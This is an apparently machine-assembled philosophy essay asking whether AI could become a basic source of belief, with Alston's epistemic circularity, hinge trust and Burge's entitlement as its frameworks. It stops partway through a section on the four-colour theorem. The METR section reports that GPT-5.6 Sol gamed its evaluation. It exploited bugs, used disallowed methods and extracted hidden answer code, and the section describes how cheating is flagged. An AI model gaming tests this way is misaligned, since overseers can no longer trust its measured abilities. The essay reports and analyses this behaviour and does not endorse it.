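# Whether Advanced AI Could Become a Basic Source of Belief

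## What makes a source of belief basic

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, a source of belief is a settled way of forming beliefs from a certain kind of input. Perception is the standard example, as when a person sees a tree and comes to believe that a tree is there. Memory, reasoning and introspection (awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings) are others. People routinely trust these sources without checking them. Philosophers call them basic because nobody can check one without using it. Testing eyesight in general, for example, requires looking at something.

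Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a new source of belief could become basic. People can check many outputs of AI systems in ordinary ways, such as by running code or looking up a quotation, but some systems could produce outputs that people cannot check. Some philosophers hold that a class of such systems could come to have the same standing as perception. Others hold that an AI system could count as one of a person's own faculties, and still others that trust in AI always depends on support from other sources. They disagree partly because "basic" has at least three meanings.

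### Reid's question and the goldfinch

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked whether people are right to trust their sources of belief as they do. He listed these sources as perception, introspection, memory, reasoning and testimony (what other people say). Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, agreed with Reid that his question is the most fundamental in epistemology and examined what an answer would require.

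Alston counts a source as reliable if it tends to yield mostly true beliefs in the conditions in which people normally use it. A source can pass this test even if a deceiving demon could make it produce false beliefs. Since reliability is a tendency, a record of past success is only evidence of it, because an unreliable source can be right by luck for a while. Alston also thinks that the reliability of perception is not self-evident, however strongly people are inclined to accept it, so anyone who wants to be justified in believing it needs reasons.

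The most direct reason to trust a source of belief would be a good track record. Suppose someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes a goldfinch is there. The obvious way to check is to go and look, but this relies on perception to gather evidence that perception can be trusted. A camera does not help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Even if one machine read the photograph and another recorded the reading, a person would still have to look at a display.

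Alston imagines an ecology as exact as the Newtonian mechanics that let astronomers locate Neptune before anyone had seen it. A scientist with such a theory might calculate, without observing the bird, that a goldfinch must have been at that spot at that moment. She would still rely on perception, both for the observations from which the theory was developed and for the facts about the garden that she put into the calculation.

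Defenders of perception often argue less directly, from its success. People who trust their senses can predict and control events, and independent observers mostly agree about what is in front of them. It would be strange if beliefs that worked so well were mostly false. Alston accepts that this success is real, but points out that people learn of it through their senses, by looking to see whether predictions came true and listening to what other observers report. He finds the same dependence in an argument inspired by Wittgenstein, that people could not share a language unless their senses were reliable. Without observation, no one could rule out that human beings are born with a common language and don't have to learn one. Alvin Plantinga, in a passage also titled *Epistemic Circularity*, adds the case of a researcher who tests human faculties scientifically by finding out what people think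 and then checking whether it is true. The researcher is human and uses the faculties under test at both stages.

A source of belief is basic if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that same source. Nobody can vindicate a basic source, that is, show that it is reliable by an argument that does not draw on it. Alston finds it plausible, but does not claim to have proved, that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. He leaves open that an argument from pure reason, of the sort Descartes attempted, might vindicate perception. Alston later argued at book length that perception is basic, and Plantinga thinks this argument gets about as close to establishing its conclusion as philosophers ever get on anything important.

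The 1986 paper drops testimony from the list without giving a reason. A likely one is that people can often check what someone told them by looking, remembering or working it out. AI outputs mostly reach people as statements, so they resemble testimony more than they resemble sight, and that counts against their being basic. But another feature of the definition supports the possibility that AI could become basic. Alston remarks that beings of some other kind might have a non-sensory way of finding out where trees and birds are, and could use it to confirm that perception is reliable. Humans have no such way. So whether a source is basic depends on the position of those who use it. In principle, a source could become basic as their other means of checking shrink, or stop being basic as those means grow, with no change in the source itself.

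### Two kinds of circle

The plainest form of circular reasoning is logical circularity, in which the conclusion is itself one of the premises: the senses are reliable, therefore the senses are reliable. Such an argument is valid and useless, since anyone who can already assert the premise has no need of it. The track-record argument for perception looks like this instead:

1. At one time, a first person formed the perceptual belief that *p*, and *p* is true.
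2. At another time, a second person formed the perceptual belief that *q*, and *q* is true.
3. And so on, through a large and carefully chosen sample.
4. Therefore, perception is a reliable source of belief.

Suppose that 97% of the perceptual beliefs in the sample turn out true, and the arguer concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among her premises, but she has reason to accept the premises only if she takes perception to be reliable, and she would have to admit this if a critic pressed her long enough. She may never have put the assumption into words, but she makes it in practice by forming beliefs as she does. Alston calls this epistemic circularity because it comes from the arguer's situation as a knower, not from the argument's logical form or the meaning of its terms.

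*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) defines epistemic circularity relative to a person. An argument for the reliability of a source is epistemically circular for someone if that person believes at least one premise as a result of using the source, and would otherwise have no justification for it. The same argument can therefore be circular for one person but not for another. A mathematician who has checked a program's proofs by hand and a layman who thinks they are correct because the program told him so could both cite the same record of success, but the argument would be circular only for the layman.

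### What the circle prevents

Alston thinks that the circle mostly does not ruin the argument. An argument gives someone justification for its conclusion only if they have justification for the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and the inference gives the conclusion justification that it did not already need to have. The circle seems to prevent the last condition from being met, because if people needed justification for believing that perception is reliable before they could trust any particular perception, the track record could not provide it.

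He replies that they do not need it. On his principle, someone who believes that there is a tree in front of her because that is how things look, and who has no overriding reason to think otherwise, has justification for that belief, even if she has not first settled anything about her senses. So she can have good premises, and from enough of them she can infer that perception is reliable. Against philosophers who want more than this, such as Laurence BonJour, he gives a regress argument. Suppose that an experience justified a belief only when accompanied by a justified belief that experiences of this kind are reliable. Why should that combination be enough without a further justified belief that it is reliable? The demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason why it should not stop at the experience.

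Because the argument is circular, it cannot convert someone who rejects the reliability of perception even in practice, since that person has no reason to grant the premises. It still works on someone in the position of Descartes in the *Meditations*, who goes on relying on his senses while wondering whether it is rational to do so. He already accepts the conclusion in practice and only has to accept it explicitly. Real doubt is a more serious obstacle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports Michael Bergmann's point that when a person comes to doubt her own colour vision, the doubt removes her justification for the colour beliefs she would need as premises to argue it away.

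Alston thought it mattered little for epistemology that circular arguments fail to persuade. He may be right about perception, which almost nobody doubts in practice. Lynch and Silva take the failure more seriously, because people who have to make decisions together owe each other reasons that the other side can recognise as reasons, and a circular argument cannot supply them. Their worry is more serious for AI, which many people distrust.

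### Why nobody can finish the job

The later sections of the 1986 paper identify a more serious problem. Suppose someone wants to show not only that perception is reliable but also that she is justified in believing it is. She offers the track record, and must then show that she is justified in believing each entry, including the one about a tree. To do this, she cites the principle that how things look justifies beliefs about what is there, but then she must show that she is justified in believing the principle. Alston assumes, and admits that this is controversial, that a way of forming beliefs can justify them only if it is reliable. On that assumption, the principle already contains the claim that perception is reliable. Her conclusion is therefore among her premises, which makes the argument logically as well as epistemically circular.

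He calls what she was after full reflective justification. A person has it for a belief when she has shown that she has justification for the belief, for every premise used in showing this, for every premise behind those, and so on until no question remains. Nobody can have it for the reliability of a basic source, or for any belief that comes from one. If a source is not basic, the reasons for trusting it come from another source, about which the same question arises. Humans have only a few kinds of source, so the chain soon reaches a basic one or returns to one it has already passed through. Therefore, no belief can be fully reflectively justified.

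Alston denies that this is a victory for scepticism. People can still know things and have justified beliefs, and they can show this about any belief they choose, though not about all their beliefs together. He compares it to tying something down with a rope. One can tie the thing as securely as one likes, but one cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on. On his view, philosophers must give up the ideal of examining every assumption one makes.

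Nobody can finish justifying trust in eyesight, so the fact that nobody could finish justifying trust in AI does not rule it out as a basic source of belief. Alston (1995), in *Reply to Critics*, cites what Reid called undue partiality, which is the arbitrariness of taking deduction for granted while demanding proof of the senses. A critic who says that AI could never be basic has to find a fault in it that perception does not share.

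### Whether a worthless source could support itself

A fortune-teller can invoke this even-handedness too. Alston illustrated this problem in a 1993 book with a crystal ball. If gazing into the ball is reliable, the gazer can use its track record to show that it is. The same is true of any way of forming beliefs, however disreputable, and he called the result "a stone instead of bread". According to Lynch and Silva, he wrote in 2006 that people who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate good sources from bad, and that epistemically circular arguments will not do this.

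Jonathan Vogel's gas gauge example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem with using a source to establish its own reliability. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates, although she has no idea whether it is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full", say, and, trusting it, that the tank is full. The two beliefs always match because she got the second from the first. After enough readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel stipulates that the gauge does work, so each step in her thinking is reliable. Reliabilism, the theory that reliably formed beliefs are justified, therefore implies that she now knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel considers this absurd and concludes that the theory is wrong. Richard Fumerton objects similarly to using perception to justify perception, and calls the circularity "pathetic".

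Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, distinguishes two objections to circular arguments. One is that they cannot persuade a doubter. The other is that they are empty, because any source could pass a test that relies on the source itself. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, but Roxanne's procedure is still open to the second objection, because she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

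Perception is somewhat better at revealing its own errors than Roxanne's gauge is. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that if people's eyes misled them at random, their beliefs would contradict one another on a massive scale and they would notice. They would not notice a systematic and consistent error, though. So checking perception against itself reveals some kinds of failure, whereas Roxanne's check reveals none. Drawing on a similar contrast, Alston (1994) says in *Precis of Perceiving God* that a practice gains "significant self-support" when relying on it lets people predict and control events. This support is circular, because people have to use their senses to learn that a prediction came true, but the prediction can still fail. Someone who trusts her eyes and reaches for a cup may find nothing there, while Roxanne cannot discover an error in this way as long as she consults only the gauge.

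That seems to be the best answer to the crystal ball, though it does not settle everything. Lynch and Silva describe two women, Susan and Sally, who both have the experience of seeing a lake. Susan believes that there is a lake. Sally believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a simulation which makes it look as if there were. Because Sally always acts as though the lake were real, she gets through life as well as Susan does and can compile a track record for her own way of forming beliefs just as easily, so practical success does not distinguish the two. Alston also stretches the notion further than the cup example would allow. He credits Christian mystical experience with self-support because it succeeds in guiding believers towards salvation, and it is hard to see how that success could visibly fail in the way a prediction can.

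The crystal ball also reveals an oddity in the 1986 definition. No good argument from any other source supports the ball, so it is trivially true that every otherwise good argument for the ball draws on the ball itself. Read literally, the definition therefore makes crystal gazing a basic source, so being basic is no sign of quality. The ball is disqualified because other sources show that its predictions are false, as when people look and find that the tall stranger has not arrived. Other sources could neither refute nor support an AI system whose outputs nobody could check.

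### Three meanings of "basic"

Being impossible to vindicate is the first of the three meanings. Philosophers also call a source basic when people may trust it by entitlement, that is, when they have a right to rely on it without first having evidence that it is reliable, a right that contrary evidence can remove. Crispin Wright, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that everyone has such a right, by default and without earning it, to take the reliability of perception for granted, because inquiry could not begin otherwise. Duncan Pritchard objects that this makes it practical to assume that perception is reliable and gives no reason to think the assumption true. (Tyler Burge has his own account of entitlement, which matters to the idea that AI could be one of our faculties. Alston for a time defended trust in established sources on the related ground that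 people have no better alternative, and by 1995 he had largely given the argument up.)

"Basic" can also describe beliefs that a person does not infer from anything else. For example, someone who sees a tree does not infer that it is there. Alston discusses Plantinga's term "properly basic", for a belief that someone may rightly hold without basing it on reasons.

Perception has all three properties, which is probably why people treat them as one, but other sources have only some of them. Deductive reasoning is on Alston's list of sources that nobody can vindicate, but it consists entirely of inference. Roxanne's belief about her tank involves no reasoning that she is aware of, but a mechanic could vindicate her gauge in ten minutes by draining the tank and measuring the fuel. Nobody can vindicate the crystal ball, and given how its predictions turn out, nobody is entitled to trust it.

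The question about AI is whether there could be a class of systems for which every otherwise good argument for their reliability would have to use premises drawn from those same systems. Even when people cannot check a particular output, they might still argue from the system's success on outputs they can check, or from what they know about how its developers built it. If either argument is good without the system's own help, the system is a derived source, not a basic one. Much also depends on how widely one defines the source. Alston notes that the same belief can count as the product of a narrow source (forming beliefs about nearby trees from how they look) or a wide one (forming beliefs about one's surroundings from the senses), and that these may differ in reliability. He could set this aside because any otherwise good argument for the reliability of perception is circular either way.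 The choice matters for AI because people can check many of "the answers of this system" but none of "the answers of this system to questions beyond human checking".

Entitlement matters when we ask about a particular user rather than about the system. Most people who consult an AI system have never tested it and could not describe its record, so whether they do anything wrong in believing it depends on whether they have a right to rely on it without that evidence. The same question arises for a pocket calculator and for an oracle, and even if users do have that right, it would not follow that either source is impossible to vindicate. Whether the belief involves inference matters for working out what could undermine it. A user who reasons "this system has been right about tax law before, so it is probably right now" loses her support if that record turns out to be false. A user who simply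 reads off the answer, as Roxanne reads her gauge, has no such premise to lose or defend.

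## The case that AI could become as basic as perception

On the most ambitious view of AI, a class of systems could become a source of belief that people could no more vindicate than they can vindicate their own eyesight. Philosophers have supplied parts of a case for this view, but nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole. Put together, the parts make the following argument:

1. In some domain, people cannot check the outputs of AI systems by their own perception, memory and reasoning, even with the help of tools they understand.
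2. There is at least one otherwise good argument that AI systems are reliable in that domain.
3. Every such argument uses premises drawn from AI outputs.
4. A source of belief is basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source.
5. Therefore, AI systems are a basic source of belief in that domain.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4, and step 1 is the main reason to believe step 3. The argument includes step 2 because Alston's definition, used in step 4, is too easy to meet on its own, as the crystal ball example shows.

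In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen supports step 1 by pointing out that scientists in many fields now depend on AI applications that are opaque in an essential way. Opacity is not quite enough, though, because a system might find the prime factors of a very long number by steps nobody could follow, and people could still confirm the answer by multiplying the factors. Step 1 concerns answers without a shortcut like this, such as a proof too long for anyone to read.

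The argument also treats AI as a separate source of belief. If believing an AI system were just a case of believing a person or reading an instrument, its standing would follow from that of testimony or perception. Freiman (2023) rejects both comparisons for conversational AI. For example, people read an instrument by perceiving signs and indicators, whereas they receive content in ordinary language from a conversational system.

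Pedersen's (2025) *AI as a pathway to knowledge* comes close to the view that AI could be basic by a different route, and requires that the AI process not take in highly inaccurate inputs. But someone who can check the inputs without AI already has the start of an independent argument for trusting the system, and a complete argument of that kind would make the system a derived source. None of these philosophers concludes that AI is basic, and most of the difficulty is in step 3. A defender could support that step by pointing to the limits of human testing, AI's role in evaluating AI, or the trust people place in a source before they can test it.

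### Outputs that outrun human tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared measurement called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it uses the average time (the geometric mean) of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, METR predicts that an agent with a two-hour horizon will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster.

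The method works only if the set includes enough tasks that the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people makes measurements near the top of the range even less reliable. In March, METR (2026) had estimated that correcting for this uncertainty might lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, and it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

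In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed, which METR calls cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these estimates robust.

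METR could not work out how capable the agent was because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It could still check the agent's work, since it had designed the tasks so that a computer could score them against clear criteria, and its staff could recognise cheating when they examined it. METR's difficulty therefore does not show that humans could no longer check what AI does. The time horizon is also not a measure of reliability in Alston's sense, since it is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time.

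METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an automatic test of success, so one might expect human checking to fail there first, but people could still judge the results.

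Besides formal tests, ordinary use can also show what AI systems can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much less ability than benchmarks suggest. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, ordinary work can still expose the limits of these systems after a benchmark has stopped being informative.

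The trend still gives the defender some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that it is expensive to have people do long tasks. For some tasks, METR already lacks reliable data on how long people take and uses experts' estimates instead. We can imagine tasks that no person could finish in a lifetime and whose results no person could score, and human tests could not measure AI's performance on those.

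Even then, step 3 would not follow. Without human tests, people lose one kind of independent argument for AI, but they don't gain a good argument that draws on AI. They might have no good argument, which would leave AI in the position of the crystal ball. They might also argue from the systems' success on questions that people can check. A defender therefore has to show that good evidence about AI exists and that people can get it only from AI.

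### Evidence about AI that comes from AI

AI systems already produce some of the evidence about AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anyone who cited the 26% figure as a reason to trust Claude with research would already be relying on Claude's judgement of research.

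AI also has a smaller part in METR's measurements. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may involve cheating. Its staff flag others by hand, and several people review every flagged attempt. If a cheating attempt escapes both methods, METR will count it as an ordinary success. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so language models contribute to a step that can greatly change the result.

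Using AI to gather evidence does not make the evidence circular in the way step 3 requires, because people may be able to get it another way. Suppose a company's models rate a million pieces of work, each of which would take a person an hour to rate. Rating them all by hand would take 500 people a year. But the company could have people rate 400 pieces drawn at random. From this sample, it could estimate how often the models' ratings match human ones, to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence. The estimate would be almost as precise for a billion pieces. So however many pieces there are, AI becomes indispensable only if a person cannot rate even one.

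According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, an outside investigator, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR also warned that one of its own estimates relies on an index of benchmarks that covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate real improvement.

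Readers cannot repeat this work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges. But they are relying on people, and they have to do so because the evidence is confidential. METR's staff could examine it. If circularity is relative to a person, as Lynch and Silva hold, a reader's argument for METR's conclusion is weak because the reader lacks evidence, but it is not circular in the sense that matters for AI.

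A more general problem for step 3 is that premises *about* AI outputs differ from premises *drawn from* them. The argument from the agreement of observers is circular for perception, but the parallel argument for AI need not be. Someone can ask several systems the same question and see that their answers agree without believing those answers. Her premise is that the systems agree, and she learned it by reading. If agreement is good evidence that the systems are right, she can argue that they are right without drawing any premise from AI, so AI is a derived source.

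A defender has two replies. The first is that agreement is poor evidence when the systems share training data or methods, because they may make the same mistakes. That weakens the independent argument, but it also removes a likely candidate for the good argument that step 2 requires. The second, more promising reply is that a body of outputs might be so large and intricate that people could tell whether its parts were consistent only by relying on an AI system's report.

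Visible success causes a similar problem. Suppose an AI system designs an alloy using a theory nobody understands, and engineers use the alloy to build a bridge. If the bridge stands, people know this by looking. Any success that people can observe for themselves gives them independent evidence of the AI's reliability, so AI could be basic only where they cannot observe its success. Perception does not face this problem, because people use it both to predict their surroundings and to discover that their predictions were wrong.

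AI might come to resemble perception in this respect if there were a science in which only AI systems could interpret the measurements. The systems would propose theories, test them against new measurements, and sometimes report that a theory had failed. Unlike Roxanne's comparison of her fuel gauge with itself, these tests could give a negative result, so they would provide some of the self-support that Alston found in perception. People outside the process could not confirm whether a theory had really passed or failed. This is the clearest case in which steps 2 and 3 could both be true, and it is much further from present practice than Anthropic's index or METR's screening.

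### Trust that comes before checking

The argument so far concerns what people could say in defence of AI, but people rely on many sources before they could say anything to defend them. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, develops this point from *On Certainty*, the notebooks in which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed propositions that people do not test because their tests take them for granted. Two examples are that there are physical objects and that the earth has existed for a very long time. Nobody could treat a fossil as evidence about the distant past without assuming that there was a distant past. Wittgenstein compared such propositions to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn.

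Coliva holds that people acquire their hinges through a basic form of trust, which she calls hinge trust. It is an unquestioning reliance on a person, on one's own senses or memory, or on an artifact such as a textbook. A child believes what adults tell her before she could have any grounds for thinking they are reliable. In doing so she learns a language and ways of finding things out, and only then can she ask whether the adults were right. On Coliva's account, people can call a source reliable because they have verified it, but they can verify it only because they began by trusting.

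This account extends easily to machines. Wittgenstein wrote that he trusted physics textbooks although he had only scattered evidence about how people produced them, and Coliva compares this to how people trust Google Maps. In *Hinges and AI* (2026), she argues that hinge trust, which has no moral connotations, explains people's trust in AI better than current accounts do. She adds that current discussions of AI are mostly about its trustworthiness, which is different from the attitude of trust.

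Koskinen's work supports the opposite view. The accounts of scientific collaboration that Koskinen discusses allow trust only between agents who can answer for their actions, and AI applications are not agents. Coliva thinks that such accounts start with trust between people and then build in features, such as goodwill, that make sense mainly for people. She sees nothing wrong with climbers saying that they trust their ropes. The dispute matters less for step 3 than for whether users have a right to rely on AI without evidence, because Alston's definition concerns arguments and does not mention trust.

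A defender could appeal to hinge trust with the example of a child who learns to read, reason and weigh evidence mainly from an AI tutor. When she later asks whether AI systems are reliable, she applies the standards of evidence the tutor taught her. Any argument she gives will depend on AI, because she would not have those standards without it.

However, learning a method from a source is different from using that source's outputs as premises. Someone who learned arithmetic from a teacher does not rely on the teacher whenever she adds, and she may one day find a mistake in the teacher's sums. Wittgenstein says he accepted an enormous amount on human authority and later found some of it confirmed and some of it disconfirmed by his own experience. Coliva agrees that people can go on to assess the sources they began by trusting, but says that in many cases they never develop the competence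 to do so. The AI tutor would therefore support step 3 only if it left its pupil unable to test it, and the support would then come from that inability rather than from the pupil having learned from the tutor.

Coliva's own distinctions also limit what hinge trust can show about AI. She thinks trust comes first in a strong sense, because nobody could acquire a language or a method of inquiry without trusting something. This cannot be true of trust in AI, since people had both before AI existed. Trust in AI could come first only in the sense that a particular child happened to start with it. Coliva adds that where the stakes are very high, it may be wise to begin with neither trust nor distrust and wait for some assurance, as climbers do when they check their ropes and practise with them in safer places before trusting them on a cliff.

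Duncan Pritchard, whom Coliva names as a dissenter, denies that people's attitude to hinges is trust. A person can trust something while remaining agnostic about whether it is true. A lost walker might, for example, follow a stranger's directions without deciding whether they are right. Nobody is agnostic in this way about having hands. Trust can also be reasonable or unreasonable, whereas Wittgenstein describes the certainty of hinges as neither. He describes it as primitive and shown in action. Pritchard thinks particular hinges express a general certainty that one's picture of the world is not fundamentally mistaken, and that they change with circumstances. For example, someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident may sensibly wonder whether she still has hands, and look.

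If Pritchard is right, trust in AI is not much like the commitments that underlie all inquiry. People can follow an AI system's advice while suspending judgement about it, and they argue about whether it is rational to do so. Coliva replies that he has taken his notion of trust from Crispin Wright or from moral accounts, and that what she means by trust comes before any attitude to a proposition. The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", but whichever word one prefers, Pritchard's comparison suggests a useful test, which is whether a person could doubt AI in general and still have a settled picture of the world from which to investigate the doubt. Most people now could. Someone who had learned nearly everything through AI might not be able to, and her trust in AI would then be much more like a hinge.

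Coliva does not treat every hinge as permanent. Writing between 1949 and 1951, Wittgenstein took it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon. People gave up that certainty two decades later but kept their ways of inquiring. Trust in AI could likewise become a fixed point in people's thinking and later cease to be one.

Early trust might still give users a kind of justification. A defender could adapt Alston's principle for perception to AI, and hold that a person is justified in believing an AI system's output unless she has an overriding reason to doubt it. She could then accept outputs without first establishing that the system is reliable, and use them to argue that it is. Alston considers a person who notices that she has assumed a principle to get the premises she uses to support it. He thinks that she may lose confidence, but that her argument remains as good as it was.

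On Alston's assumptions, though, such a principle holds only for a source that is actually reliable. So the proposal can show that people could be justified in relying on an uncheckable AI system if the system were reliable, but it can't help them find out whether it is. Alston also mentions a different idea of justification, on which people are justified if they have violated no intellectual obligation. The AI tutor's pupil might well be justified in that sense, because nobody could blame her for trusting the only teacher she had, whether or not it was reliable.

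### Which systems and which questions

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what one counts as a single source. Alston did not need to settle this for perception, but for AI one must choose which systems and which questions to include, and these two choices affect the verdict in opposite ways.

| Systems included | Questions of every kind | Only questions beyond human checking |
|---|---|---|
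| One model | Not basic, because people can check many of its answers | Not basic if a different model supplies a good argument for it |
| All of one developer's models | Not basic, for the same reason | Not basic if another developer's models supply a good argument for them |
| All AI systems | Not basic while people can check a fair sample of the answers | Basic if a good argument exists and every such argument draws on AI |

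Counting more systems as one source makes circularity more likely, because checks that were outside the source are now inside it. If an older Claude model rated a newer one's work, an argument from the ratings would be circular for Claude models as a family, but not for the newer model alone. If an OpenAI model made the ratings instead, the argument would no longer be circular for Claude, but it would still be circular for AI as a whole.

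Including more questions has the opposite effect, because people can check AI's answers to many of them without relying on AI. They can run code, look up a quotation or see whether a design works. These checks provide evidence about AI as a general source. The defender therefore has to combine the widest class of systems with the narrowest range of questions.

That combination could look contrived. The widest class puts a chess program together with a system that translates Finnish, though their reliability may be unrelated. In the defender's favour, a source of belief is a settled way of forming beliefs, so it depends partly on what the believer does. Testimony counts as a single source even though some speakers are dishonest. If people form a general habit of believing what AI systems tell them, that habit could count as a single source in the same way. If they trust only some systems on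 some subjects, which seems more sensible, it is harder to see a single source.

Restricting the claim to a narrow range of questions is harder to defend. If someone glimpses a bird that nobody else saw and nobody will find again, nobody can check that belief. It would be odd to conclude that fleeting glimpses are a separate basic source, since people trust them because of what they know about eyesight in general. A critic will likewise treat AI's uncheckable answers as part of a wider source that people can test. The critic must then show that AI's success on the questions people can check is good evidence about the rest, which is a separate dispute.

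In a footnote, Alston imagines an opponent who says that when she sees a typewriter, she assumes only that vision is reliable about typewriters or similar objects, not that perception in general is reliable. He concedes this, but points out that an adequate inductive argument for perception would have to cover all the senses and everything that people perceive, so the narrow assumptions behind it would add up to the general one. This is not true of AI, because an inductive argument for AI in general would cover code, quotations and designs as well as uncheckable answers, and in many of these areas its premises would come from perception and human reasoning. So, unlike perception, which is basic however one divides it, AI is basic only on some divisions, if at all.

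### Basic in a domain and basic without qualification

AI could be a basic source of belief in one domain even though people need other sources to use it, such as perception to read or hear its outputs. Alston's definition requires that any good argument for a source's reliability draw on that source, but the argument can draw on other sources too. He counts inductive reasoning as basic, although it must get much of its material from perception.

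AI's dependence on perception makes it less basic in one respect, since people who doubted their senses altogether could learn nothing from an AI system, while people who doubted AI altogether would still have their senses. Any argument that AI is reliable in some domain will also draw on perception repeatedly. To be fully as basic as perception, AI would have to be a source on which other inquiries depend. It would not be enough that its reliability on some difficult questions was impossible to vindicate.

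The boundaries of the domain are also less stable than those of perception, because they depend on what tests people have devised and what skills they have kept. METR's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May, and by November it had added longer ones. In another area the boundary might move the other way, as AI improves or people lose the skills to check it. A defender can accept all this and say that AI is basic wherever and as long as people have no independent argument.

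Whether a source is basic also depends on whose abilities count. A layman who believes a proof only because a program produced it can't support that belief in any other way on his own. But he can ask specialists who have checked the proof, and their testimony is a source that doesn't depend on AI. The program is therefore a derived source for him too. It would become basic for him if no specialists were left who could check its proofs, or if he could no longer recognise them without asking an AI system.

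## The view that AI could count as one of our own faculties

The case for AI as a basic source depends on showing that nobody could argue for its reliability without its help. Some philosophers have instead suggested that a person might trust a machine without testing it because it has become part of her own thinking. On this view she may rely on it much as she relies on her memory, and asking for its track record would be as odd as asking for her memory's.

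Philosophers have developed the idea in two ways. Tyler Burge argued that a computer can carry out a person's own reasoning for her. Others have asked whether a device could fit so well into a person's mind that it functions as one of her faculties, even if she has no idea how it works. The difference matters most for opaque systems, which include most of today's AI.

### Relying on memory in a proof

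Burge thinks that a person can have a right to a belief either through justification, which requires having reasons for the belief, or through entitlement, which does not. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, a detective is justified in believing that a suspect is guilty because she knows that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon and that he had a strong motive. A child who sees an apple on the table is entitled to believe that it is there, though she could not defend her trust in her eyes. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, explains that Burge wants to avoid theories on which young children and animals know nothing because they cannot give reasons.

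Burge thinks only some of the beliefs people form without reasons have this support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a perceptual belief has it only if the belief comes from a properly working natural ability and if beliefs of that type are reliable in the kind of environment that helped give the person's perceptions their content. The person need not know that these conditions hold. Burge's entitlement is therefore harder to get than Crispin Wright's, which everyone has by default.

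Memory has a similar role in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a long proof needs a lemma, a minor result, for her next step. She remembers that she has already proved it, and carries on. For Burge, her premise is the lemma itself, and she needs no further premise about how often her memory is right. He denies that she has done an experiment on her own brain, or that she should have tested her memory first. As Duede and Davey point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, if such a premise were needed, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories. She can still lose her right to rely on her memory, for instance if she finds that she has been misremembering all morning.

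Burge calls this purely preservative memory. Unlike remembering one's fourteenth birthday party or a fact about Cuba, it only keeps an earlier step of reasoning available, along with whatever support that step already had. Without this kind of memory, people would have to establish each step again every time they used it, and no reasoning that took any time could succeed.

### The four-colour theorem

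The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977. In Duede and Davey's simplified account, Appel and Haken argued that the theorem would follow if four colours were enough for each of 1,834 basic maps. Checking a large map takes a very long time, so they used a supercomputer, which ran continuously for more than a month to check them all. No one has checked the whole set by hand or found a proof that people can check without a computer.

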